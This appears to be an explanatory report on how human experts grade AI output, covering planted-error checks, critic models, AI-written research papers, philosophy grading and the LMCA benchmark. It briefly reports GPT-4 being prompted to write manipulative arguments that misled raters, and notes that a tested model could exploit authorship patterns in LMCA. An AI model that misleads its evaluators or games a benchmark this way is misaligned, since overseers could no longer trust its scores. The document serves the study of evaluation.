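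A manager might not notice that contractors are asking a model for their ratings, because those ratings would usually be good. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer to another and only one of the two was right, its own was right about 97% of the time. Most of the harm comes when the model is wrong, and those are the cases a developer most needs a human to catch. Two contractors who ask the same model will also tend to agree, so paying bonuses for agreement could encourage the practice.

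If a model writes both a question and its answer key, the question will probably be easy for a similar model, which may also get credit for repeating a mistake in the key.

One way to look for hidden AI use is to include questions that popular chatbots get wrong in a distinctive way. A rater who keeps giving those wrong answers deserves a closer look, but shouldn't be accused automatically, since people make some of the same mistakes without AI.

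### Testing raters on known errors

Agreement rates don't measure how many errors every rater missed. In another part of FindTheFlaws, two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery. Both flagged 598 sentences, and only one of them flagged another 479. If every flagged sentence was flawed, and the doctors worked independently and equally well, then each caught about 71% of the flaws, and both missed about 96. If they had the same gaps in their knowledge, they would have missed more, but we couldn't tell that from their ratings.

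Giving raters answers with known errors avoids this assumption. Recchia and colleagues used some errors that models had made naturally and some that they planted. For the programming tasks, GPT-4 inserted bugs into working code, and the team kept only the bugs that made the program fail a test. The table shows how human experts did on several kinds of material:

| Material | Flawed items that experts recognised | Flawed items where they named the recorded error |
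|---|---|---|
| Long answers to hard medical questions | 44% | 34% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | 90% | 85% |
| Programs with planted bugs | 98% | |
| Explanations of whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| Explanations with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | | 26% |

The legal and surgical rows are probably too favourable, because both exclude sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed, and the surgical row also uses a majority vote of three doctors. A Claude model classified whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some noise to the last column.

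The medical row excludes the 97 questions where neither original clinician matched the key. Of GPT-4's remaining 222 answers, 62 (28%) were right. New clinicians accepted 92% of the right answers, but also 56% of the wrong ones. They accepted 66% of the answers overall, so a developer who relied on their approval would have estimated the model's score at more than double its actual value.

Known errors can help to correct such a score. If raters accept a share *a* of all answers, a share *c* of the correct ones and a share *f* of the flawed ones, the true share of correct answers is

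(*a* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

For the medical answers, the formula estimates GPT-4's true score at (0.66 − 0.56) / (0.92 − 0.56), or 28%. But the correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the developer had planted obvious errors and the clinicians had accepted only 10% of them, the estimate would have been about 68%.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is somewhat artificial. They asked scientists to write errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, which is better than changing a number at random, but a model's natural mistakes may still look different. The best test would combine planted errors with real ones found by other means.

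### A second rater who argues against the answer

Another check is to have someone argue that the answer is wrong before the rater decides. Most experiments on this have used an AI model as the critic. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's criticisms. In later studies, judges who followed a debate between two models were more accurate than judges who heard from only one.

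Many of those debates were about short stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Hiding the story is an artificial way to make judges ignorant, and the results may not apply to a doctor who can see the whole answer but doesn't know the drug.

The critic can also argue against a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 argue both for and against each of 648 programs, whether or not the program worked. When ordinary instructions failed, they told it to imagine a manipulative programmer. Human programmers recognised 92% of the misleading arguments, but they could settle a dispute by running the code. Clinicians usually have no equivalent check, and the persuasion results suggest that a long list of objections may sway them. So a critic also needs testing on good answers, to measure how often it persuades raters to reject them.

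### Graders who already know the result

A grader who has already worked out the answer has less need to rely on how convincing a response sounds. Kirgis and colleagues took the main research question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in tabular data that may make a model unreliable.

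Researchers gave each question to an AI agent (a program that can carry out long tasks by itself) running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they relied on hand-picked or artificial data and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the second question himself, could also name the earlier studies that the agent's paper largely repeated, an overlap that a reviewer from another field could easily have missed.

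These graders may have been biased. They knew an AI had written the papers, had spent months on a different approach, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. But some of the faults don't depend on taste. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, for example, and AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones.

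The AI reviewer in the agent's setup never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that it could recognise quality, because it might have rejected any paper. The human graders' rejections don't show this either, because the sample contained no good paper for them to accept. Adding an unlabelled strong paper by other researchers on the same question would show whether the graders could recognise good work that took a different route from their own.

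The rejections are convincing evidence about these two papers, but two is far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The method still has an advantage over sending AI-written papers to a conference, where a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in.

### When the model knows more than its raters

Recchia and colleagues found that, on the hard medical questions, o3-mini recognised 78% of the flawed answers and the clinicians recognised 44%. Some of that gap may arise because the questions come from a collection described in a 2021 paper, so the answers could have been in o3-mini's training data. But o3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer models probably exceed their raters' knowledge on many more questions.

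Raters who don't know the answer can still find some errors. A programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. Anyone can notice that an answer contradicts itself or ignores an instruction. Nguyen's main objection to the agent's paper was that the agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that none could work. A reader can see that this conclusion doesn't follow without knowing the field.

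Errors of specialist fact are harder for raters to catch. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models that did a task better were also better at judging answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. The same may well be true of people, in which case a doctor who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to catch it. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right conclusion is harder still to catch, because a rater who knows the conclusion has little reason to look further. Experts named the recorded flaw in only 26% of such explanations, even for programs.

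Omissions may be the hardest errors for expert raters to catch, because nothing in the text looks wrong. A clinician who has never heard of a rare drug interaction won't notice that the answer omits it.

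## Why are answers in philosophy hard to grade?

Much of philosophy consists of conceptual questions, which have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for settling them, although arguments can still make progress on them. A doctor can look up a doubtful claim about a drug, but there is no such reference for claims about free will. Philosophers still regularly mark essays on these questions, and their marks combine several judgements, some much easier to check than others.

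### What a grader may be judging

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who has done contract work for AI companies, published a question he thinks a leading model answers better than he would expect his graduate students to. According to Leiter Reports' *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* (2026), he asked what challenges face somebody who accepts both "Ramsey-style analytic functionalism about mental categories" and "a theistic argument from design".

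The first view concerns what words such as "pain" and "belief" mean. Frank Ramsey devised the underlying technique for scientific theories in the 1920s, and David Lewis later applied it to the mind. Start with what people ordinarily assume about mental states, for example that injury causes pain and pain causes wincing. Call this theory *T*, replace each mental word in it with a variable, and let *x*₁ stand where "pain" stood. Then

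*S* is in pain if and only if ∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ [*T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and *S* is in *x*₁].

Pain is whatever state has the causes and effects that people ordinarily associate with pain. Defenders of the argument from design hold that a planning mind best explains the order in nature.

Here is an invented answer to Greco's question:

> For a functionalist, a mind is a system of states that cause one another and cause behaviour. A designer who planned the universe would need a vast number of such states, so the designer's mind would itself be complex and orderly. But according to the design argument, complex order requires a designer. So the designer needs a designer too, and the argument never reaches God.

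Suppose a theist and an atheist, both good philosophers, mark it from 1 to 5:

| What they judge | Theist | Atheist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the two positions | 3 | 3 |
| Logical validity | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance of the objection | 4 | 4 |
| Originality | 2 | 2 |
| Plausibility of the premises | 2 | 4 |
| Truth of the conclusion | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Both take marks off for accuracy because the first sentence leaves out perception. Functionalists define mental states partly by their causes outside the mind, which can be checked in a textbook. The omission also hides a second challenge. A God without a body has no sense organs, so it's unclear what would play the role of seeing or hearing.

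Validity doesn't depend on what the graders think about God. If complex order requires a designer, and the designer's mind is complex and orderly, then the designer needs a designer. The answer's final step also needs the unstated assumption that nothing designed God.

Relevance is a bit less clear-cut. Evolution is a serious objection to some design arguments, but it has nothing to do with functionalism, so an answer about evolution would be off topic. David Hume made much the same objection as this answer in the 18th century, without functionalism, so one grader could say that the objection doesn't need functionalism. Another could reply that functionalism blocks a traditional defence, that God's mind is simple and has no parts.

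The model's answer also got a low mark for originality because Hume had already made its objection. Greco chose his question because philosophers seldom discuss the two ideas together, so a model can't just summarise an existing debate. But it can still reuse an old objection, and a grader who hasn't read Hume may think the model invented it. Even a grader who looks for an earlier source and finds none can't be sure that the point is new.

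The two graders disagree about the premise that complex order requires a designer. The theist thinks this misstates the design argument, which claims only that design is the best explanation of the order we see. In the theist's view, an explanation can be good even if nobody can explain the designer. The atheist thinks this excuses the theist too easily from explaining the designer. Neither has misread the answer, and their marks for the truth of the conclusion mostly reflect what they already believed.

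The two graders' scores differ by one point only because they disagree about the premises and the conclusion. Some projects ask graders to score the argument and ignore the conclusion, but these two would still disagree about the premises.

### How far philosophers disagree

The best figures on philosophers' views come from *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), which reports a survey from late 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, mostly in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The percentages below are the shares of respondents who accepted or leaned towards an answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many gave their own.

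| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatible with determinism, 59.2% | Incompatible, but we have it, 18.8%; we have none, 11.2% |
| The mind | Physical, 51.9% | Not physical, 32.1% |
| Aesthetic value | Objective, 43.5% | Subjective, 40.6% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes, 39.0% | Take one box, 31.2% |
| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology (duties), 32.1%; consequentialism (outcomes), 30.6% |
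| Consciousness | Functionalism, 33.0% | Dualism, 22.0%; identity with brain states, 13.3% |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

If graders marked the most popular answer to each of these six questions as correct, the philosophers surveyed would average about 44%. A model that had memorised the survey would score 100% without showing that it could do philosophy.

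The answer key would also depend on which philosophers its writers asked. Among all respondents to the 2020 survey, slightly more thought aesthetic value was objective than subjective. In the mostly highly ranked departments chosen for comparison with the 2009 survey, more thought it was subjective. In 2009, more philosophers in comparable departments had thought it was objective.

An answer key written by one expert has the same problem, but worse. MedEthEx, an early program, learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program needed a definite verdict for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. It could only approximate what its trainer would say.

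Hiring several graders may not reveal the disagreement. Only 18.9% of respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, so a panel of three respondents picked at random to grade the answer about design would include no theist 53% of the time. Its members might then agree closely about the premises because none of them held the view being criticised.

Philosophers agree on some questions. In the survey, 79.5% accepted that there is an external world we can know about, and 95.1% that some adult humans are conscious. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that a majority view is a guide to truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Dan Kaufman, a philosopher writing on Leiter Reports (2026), is sure that it doesn't. He argues that every significant question has been in dispute for millennia and that supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. He cites functionalism,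 which he calls a dead letter until the excitement about AI revived it. This is a poor example, because functionalism was already the most popular view of consciousness in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Most respondents were also less pessimistic than he is, with 56.2% saying there was a lot of philosophical knowledge and only 3.6% saying there was none.

An answer key can still cover much of philosophy, such as what a defender of taking both boxes would say or which premise an argument needs. Logic isn't entirely neutral, since 26.4% of respondents favoured some non-classical logic, but this would rarely affect an argument as simple as the one about the designer.

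### Bad hands and bad philosophy

Image generators used to be notorious for drawing hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, written while this was still common, compares the problem to AI systems reasoning badly about philosophy. Wei Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in both AI and philosophy, thinks the two problems share some obstacles. In both cases, good examples make up a small share of the training data, and there are many unhelpful ones.

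But anybody can see that a hand has six fingers, so developers quickly find out whether a fix has worked. They also understand how hands are built and can take more photographs of them. Wei Dai argues that developers have none of these advantages in philosophy, where they can't quickly produce more good work, lack a clear account of what makes it good, and can't easily tell whether a model is improving.

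In a comment under the post, he adds a worry that applies to expert ratings. Models were then so bad at philosophy that almost nobody trusted them with it. If they came to seem much better than they really were, many more people would trust them, and it could be hard to persuade them to stop.

A trained reader can quickly spot some errors in philosophy, such as an answer that contradicts itself or attributes functionalism to Descartes. Developers can get quick feedback on these errors, so models will probably improve on them first. Their answers would then look more competent even if their premises were no better, which is close to the false improvement that Wei Dai fears. His argument therefore seems too strong when applied to accuracy and validity, but about right when applied to premises.

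Another commenter points out that philosophical traditions have different standards. Analytic philosophers value explicit definitions and step-by-step arguments. Someone who works in the style of Jacques Derrida may not regard work written that way as philosophy at all, and analytic philosophers often think the same of work in Derrida's style. About 80% of the survey's respondents called themselves analytic, so graders recruited from the same departments would mostly share one set of standards.

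### Can graders recognise better philosophy than they can write?

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* as a personal guest post for the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The essay argues that people can usually recognise good philosophy. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was doing very good moral philosophy than to do it at his level.

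If so, philosophers could grade models on competence, without requiring agreement, and developers could use the grades to build a model slightly better than the philosophers. That model would grade the next one, and so on up an "escalating ladder". Developers could also train several models separately and trust the conclusions they converged on.

Parfit is an easy case because philosophers can draw on decades of discussion of his work. A grader reading a new, unsigned argument has no such help. Convergence is also weaker evidence if the models learned from the same books, just as two clinicians with the same training may make the same mistake. Errors could then build up from one round of the ladder to the next. If each round had an independent 10% chance of rewarding something that only looked like better philosophy, all ten rounds would avoid this error only about 35% of the time.

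Bentham's Bulldog concedes that graders may eventually reach a level where they can't recognise work better than their own, and that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally competent. In that case, moving up from one level of competence to the next could lead to either view. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

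The essay also describes a plan from Carl Shulman as "arguably the most promising". Developers would train many advanced systems to reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to the systems that did best. Nobody would need to grade the philosophical answers. But the method that best predicts elections might work poorly in ethics, where, according to the essay itself, a good reasoner who starts with the wrong intuitions may never reach the right view.

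The essay also argues that people already know the answers to some hard philosophical questions, so whatever allows them to know should work for machines too. One example is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she remembers no earlier waking. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one third. In the PhilPapers survey, 27.7% of those who answered agreed, 18.6% said one half, and 53.4% gave some other response. The blogger may be right, but a grader couldn't use that claim to knowledge to mark someone else's answer.

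Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) in a personal capacity, is hopeful about progress but more cautious about evaluation. He compares philosophy with other work that is hard to test, such as long-range forecasting and arguments that a new AI system is safe. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 today, but researchers can check the same forecaster's predictions for next year. They can also test safety arguments on less dangerous systems. He thinks philosophers never get this kind of feedback, especially in ethics. They may reach a consensus, but that doesn't show it is correct.

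Carlsmith doesn't assume that every philosophical question has an objective answer. He uses "human-like" philosophy to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. A grader would then have to judge whether an answer extends our concepts as we would want, for example when the question is whether some new form of persuasion counts as manipulation. People may disagree about how to extend a concept, even after long reflection.

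Like Bentham's Bulldog, he hopes to use people's ability to evaluate reasoning they couldn't have produced. He sees this as one step, and wants AI to help take evaluation beyond what the best human graders can do. He also distinguishes the ability to do good philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects advanced systems to have the ability eventually, and worries more about whether they will use it. A high grade on a set question is better evidence of the ability than of the disposition.

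Graders can most plausibly recognise work that is better than their own when they are judging an argument's validity and relevance. A philosopher who would never have thought of the regress objection can follow it easily once somebody states it. But a grader can understand a premise without knowing whether it's true.

### Passing for Daniel Dennett

One way to avoid grading answers is to test whether people can tell a model's philosophy from a philosopher's. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tried this with Daniel Dennett, who was known for his work on consciousness and free will. In March 2022 they trained GPT-3 further on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett wrote short answers to ten questions, and the researchers collected four answers of similar length from the model for each question. They removed a few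 unsuitable answers but did not select for quality.

Participants had to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would give 20%.

| Group | People | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Members of the public with a degree | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to score at least 80%. Among the blog readers, 45% had a PhD in philosophy. Members of the public saw only five of the questions and had to pick out the "actual human philosopher". Their result wasn't significantly different from guessing.

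Even the experts' 51% was partly due to clues unrelated to philosophy. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" but the model didn't, and some participants noticed the difference. The experts averaged 44% on the other eight questions.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues call this an indirect measure of quality and stress that it wasn't a Turing test, because nobody could ask follow-up questions. They still conclude that, by this measure, the model's answers were often very good, but the answers themselves suggest otherwise. Asked whether people have free will and which kinds of freedom are worth having, the model replied that the question was huge and complex and that there were different types of freedom, one of which was freedom from physical constraint. This answers neither question,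 but it sounds like the opening of something Dennett might say, and 11 of the 25 experts took it for his answer. Eight chose the real one.

The test can also count a reasonable judgement as a mistake. Asked whether a robot could have beliefs, Dennett joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is to have a baby, and only five experts picked his answer. Eleven picked the model's reply that some existing robots probably had beliefs. That reply was arguably closer to Dennett's published work, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence about chess computers having limited beliefs.

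GPT-3 is far behind today's models, so the experiment now matters mainly for what it shows about the test. A model can pass by copying a philosopher's habits in a paragraph too short to need much of an argument, and it can fail even when its answers are better. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations more highly than people's when they didn't know the source, but they could still tell which were GPT-4's more often than chance. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, reports that the human evaluations came from undergraduates and attributes the higher ratings to the model's style.

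### A model's advice against an ethicist's

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger human comparison: the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in The New York Times. In the study, 900 people recruited online rated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 of these dilemmas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports from the preprint that they rated the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Their ratings of how nuanced the advice was did not differ significantly between the two.

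The preprint, as quoted by Scientific American, claimed that models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers more carefully to *perceived* expertise. Without an answer key, readers who rate advice as morally correct are largely reporting that they agree with it. If Appiah tells somebody that they owe their difficult brother an apology, and most readers disagree, they will rate his advice lower whether or not he's right. The persuasion experiments with debaters also showed that people are poor at noticing false claims in a conversation, so their ratings of accuracy should be treated with caution too.

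The study is decent evidence that GPT-4o could write advice that ordinary readers liked at least as much as a good newspaper column. This is useful to know because many people ask chatbots for such advice. The study doesn't show how other ethicists would judge the model's arguments, and they might notice a consideration that both the model and the readers had missed.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reduced the effect of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, then asked people with experience of ethical decisions which advice was more useful. This compares content better, but advice can be useful to a manager even if it rests on a bad argument.

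### How much of the difficulty is special to philosophy?

Graders of legal work face many of the same problems. A legal memo can be accurate and well argued but rest on a reading of a statute that another lawyer rejects. Lawyers can at least consult the statute and earlier cases, and a court may eventually rule. The ruling gives later graders something to compare answers with, though it doesn't prove that the losing side reasoned badly. Long-range forecasters wait longer for an outcome, but, as Carlsmith says, researchers can test forecasting methods on shorter-range forecasts.

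Criticism of art and literature is the closest parallel to philosophy. Later events don't settle whether a novel is good, and philosophers are almost evenly divided on whether aesthetic value is objective. The students who compared short stories barely agreed with one another. Philosophy is probably easier to grade in one respect, because philosophers usually set out steps that a reader can check, and critics often don't.

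Most of philosophy's grading problems also occur in some other field, but few fields have so many at once. Philosophers also disagree unusually deeply about what counts as evidence. When the survey asked which methods were most useful or important, 49.5% supported philosophy based on intuitions, such as the feeling that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others, while 29.0% rejected it. For experimental philosophy, which often uses surveys and psychological experiments, 32.6% were in favour and 35.9% against. Two graders can therefore agree on every step of an argument and still disagree about whether its starting point counts as evidence.

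## How have researchers scored philosophical reasoning?

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of philosophical reasoning that doesn't require anyone to settle a philosophical question. In the test, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a model reads a position and a critique of it, then rates the critique. Its score depends on how close its ratings come to those of human experts. Two philosophers who disagree about whether God exists may still agree that a particular objection fails, and the test relies on this kind of agreement.

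The main example is utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. One critic says it gives counterintuitive verdicts in cases like the trolley problem. Another says it fails when the amount of good is infinite. A reader can see that the first critique is more central, and that the second hardly matters to someone who defends the view only for finite cases, without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

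Cooper and colleagues admit that this premise is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often accept the same arguments as important, which is why textbooks concentrate on arguments. As with Parfit's work, though, decades of discussion have shown which textbook arguments matter, and the test also requires people to agree about critiques they have never seen.

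### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down what it argues |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing (0 is best) |
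| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The rubric defines the first two fairly exactly. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that refuted X would lower the probability of Z from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third, so the centrality of attacking X is about 1/3.

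Strength multiplied by centrality measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. A product of 0.25 means someone who fully believed the position should now be 75% confident in it.

Raters often can't tell how much of a critique's weakness to attribute to its centrality and how much to its strength. For a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, Cooper gave a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67. Another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products of these scores are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products.

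Adding bad arguments to a good one doesn't lower a critique's product of strength and centrality. If a critique contains one sound refutation and nine mistakes, raters should give it the same product as the refutation alone, then deduct marks for correctness. The overall rating starts from the product and adjusts for everything else, so a perfect refutation buried in errors and waffle might get 0.5.

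Appeals to authority don't count towards a critique's score for strength, so a critique saying that most philosophers reject dualism gets a zero for strength unless it also explains what is wrong with dualism. This rule keeps the survey of philosophers' opinions from indirectly becoming an answer key.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

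1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who believes there are no moral obligations could accept it without contradiction, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

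Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Its response notes that premise 1 describes a belief, but states that it "smuggles in normative content" and labels the mistake a well-known fallacy. The response looks careful, with a paragraph on each criterion, but it doesn't address whether reporting a belief commits you to it. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure. They found that worked examples made a model's reasoning more thorough and prevented some of these mistakes.

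A better critique attacks premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1, and all gave it full marks for strength.

Full marks may be too generous. A defender could reply that premise 2 doesn't imply any obligation by itself, since it could be true of an aunt whose only beliefs are about the weather. The puzzle is partly about whether a premise like that counts as a moral claim. The critique is clearly much better than the first one, but I expect some philosophers outside the team would give it 0.7 or 0.8.

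### Who rated what

The 2025 paper covers 951 critiques of 442 positions. Most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and some came from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated large numbers of critiques and picked from those on which its best automated graders disagreed. This is a mild form of adversarial filtering, since when two graders disagree, at least one must be wrong.

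Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Five other raters each rated between 25 and 211, bringing the total to 1,458 ratings. Raters couldn't see where a critique came from, and they took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short one.

The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI. The figure of 1,458 in the earlier paper counts ratings, not critiques. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. Subtracting one rating per critique leaves 679 extra ratings, and about 50 critiques received at least three of these each. So at least 60% of the critiques were rated by only one person.

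### From ratings to scores

The obvious measure of a model's accuracy, the average squared difference between its ratings and the human ratings, rewards models for avoiding extreme ratings. If every human rating were 0 or 1 and a model leaned towards the correct one 80% of the time, its average squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, and 0.16 if it answered 0.17 or 0.83 instead. In 2025, only a few leading models did better on this measure than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average rating.

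Cooper and colleagues therefore used a ranking measure. Take two critiques of the same position to which the human gave overall ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, with *r*₁ higher. The model's loss is

- 0 if it also ranks the first critique higher
- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if it ranks the second higher
- (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/2 if it gives both the same rating.

The researchers average this penalty over the pairs of critiques for each position, then over positions. A model is penalised only 0.02 for ranking a critique rated 0.43 above one rated 0.45, but about 1 for preferring the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia to the good one.

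GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get half of the comparisons wrong, so the average gap between two critiques must have been about 0.346. GPT-5 therefore got roughly 23% of the comparisons wrong (0.080/0.346), with larger gaps counting for more.

A ranking says nothing about absolute quality. A model that gave the bad critique 0.90 and the good one 0.95 would lose nothing. The second measure covers this by comparing all the ratings. With Δ for the difference between the model's value and the human's, the loss is

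0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the human rated the critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall ratings count, weighted equally, because the other ratings mean little when a critique is incomprehensible.

For the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and matched hers on the rest. Its loss against her ratings is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, compared with 0.02 and 0.045 for the two other human raters.

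The current version of LMCA uses a simpler measure. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that always gave exactly half the experts' average would score 100, so the score doesn't show whether a rating of 0.9 from a model means the same as a 0.9 from an expert.

### Agreement before and after discussion

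On the 209 critiques in the paper that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 on the second measure, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. The results for two other colleagues were similar (0.151 and 0.159).

The team also ran a more careful check on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences and could change their ratings, though not merely because others disagreed. The table gives the average loss compared with the final average rating:

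| Ratings | Loss |
|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after double-checking, before discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The first row is the best evidence of agreement. The final ratings are closer partly because people found points they had overlooked, but also because eight hours with colleagues tends to make people's opinions more alike, even if nobody means to give in. Each person's final rating is also part of the average.

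Cooper's own first ratings were near the worse end of the range. Some dated from earlier versions of the rubric, which may explain part of the gap. Double-checking removed much of the gap, but she double-checked nearly all of her ratings in this set. In the rest of the dataset, she mainly rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best automated graders, so a mistake she shared with the graders would not have prompted a recheck.

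Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text. The raters even disagreed about the main conclusion of a blog post that Oesterheld himself had written. In other cases they differed over what background knowledge to assume. For example, one position compares choosing a deaf embryo to deafening a newborn, and the critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for a particular person. That view appeals to many people at first but has well-known problems, so a rater has to decide whether to judge the critique with those problems in mind.

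Three disagreements stayed large. One was over a critique of the position that only outside interference can make a person unfree. The critique was that if somebody whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, so is somebody born without legs. Three raters gave the critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and Cooper gave it 0.35, because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

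Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions can greatly reduce subjectivity but can't remove it. Their claim has some support from a single case, in which raters with opposite views of a critique's conclusion still agreed closely on the critique's strength.

### One rater and her colleagues

In the comparison about freedom, Cooper was the outlier among the four raters. If she had been the only rater, a model that agreed with the other three would have lost points. The same must happen elsewhere in the dataset, but nobody can tell where because each critique has only one rating. A high LMCA score therefore mostly shows that a model can predict Cooper's judgement.

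The other raters' agreement helps to show that her judgement isn't merely personal, but they have worked together for years on decision theory and AI safety and probably share a taste in arguments. If so, their agreement overstates how far philosophers in general would agree, as with the panel that happened to contain no theist.

Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. They planned to have more critiques rated twice, and the larger dataset does have more double ratings. They also found that raters' opposing intuitions caused much less trouble than unclear texts did, but raters with similar intuitions would find the same thing. It would be better to give the 52 critiques to philosophers with no connection to the team, including some theists and some who don't work in the analytic tradition. At ten minutes per critique, this would take each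 of them little more than a working day.

### Guessing who wrote the critique

Raters couldn't see who wrote each critique, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious when a model had. A rater who expects model-written critiques to be bad may mark them down. Model-written critiques in the dataset are also disproportionately weak, and the team's own long ones are almost always strong, so a model being tested can exploit that pattern.

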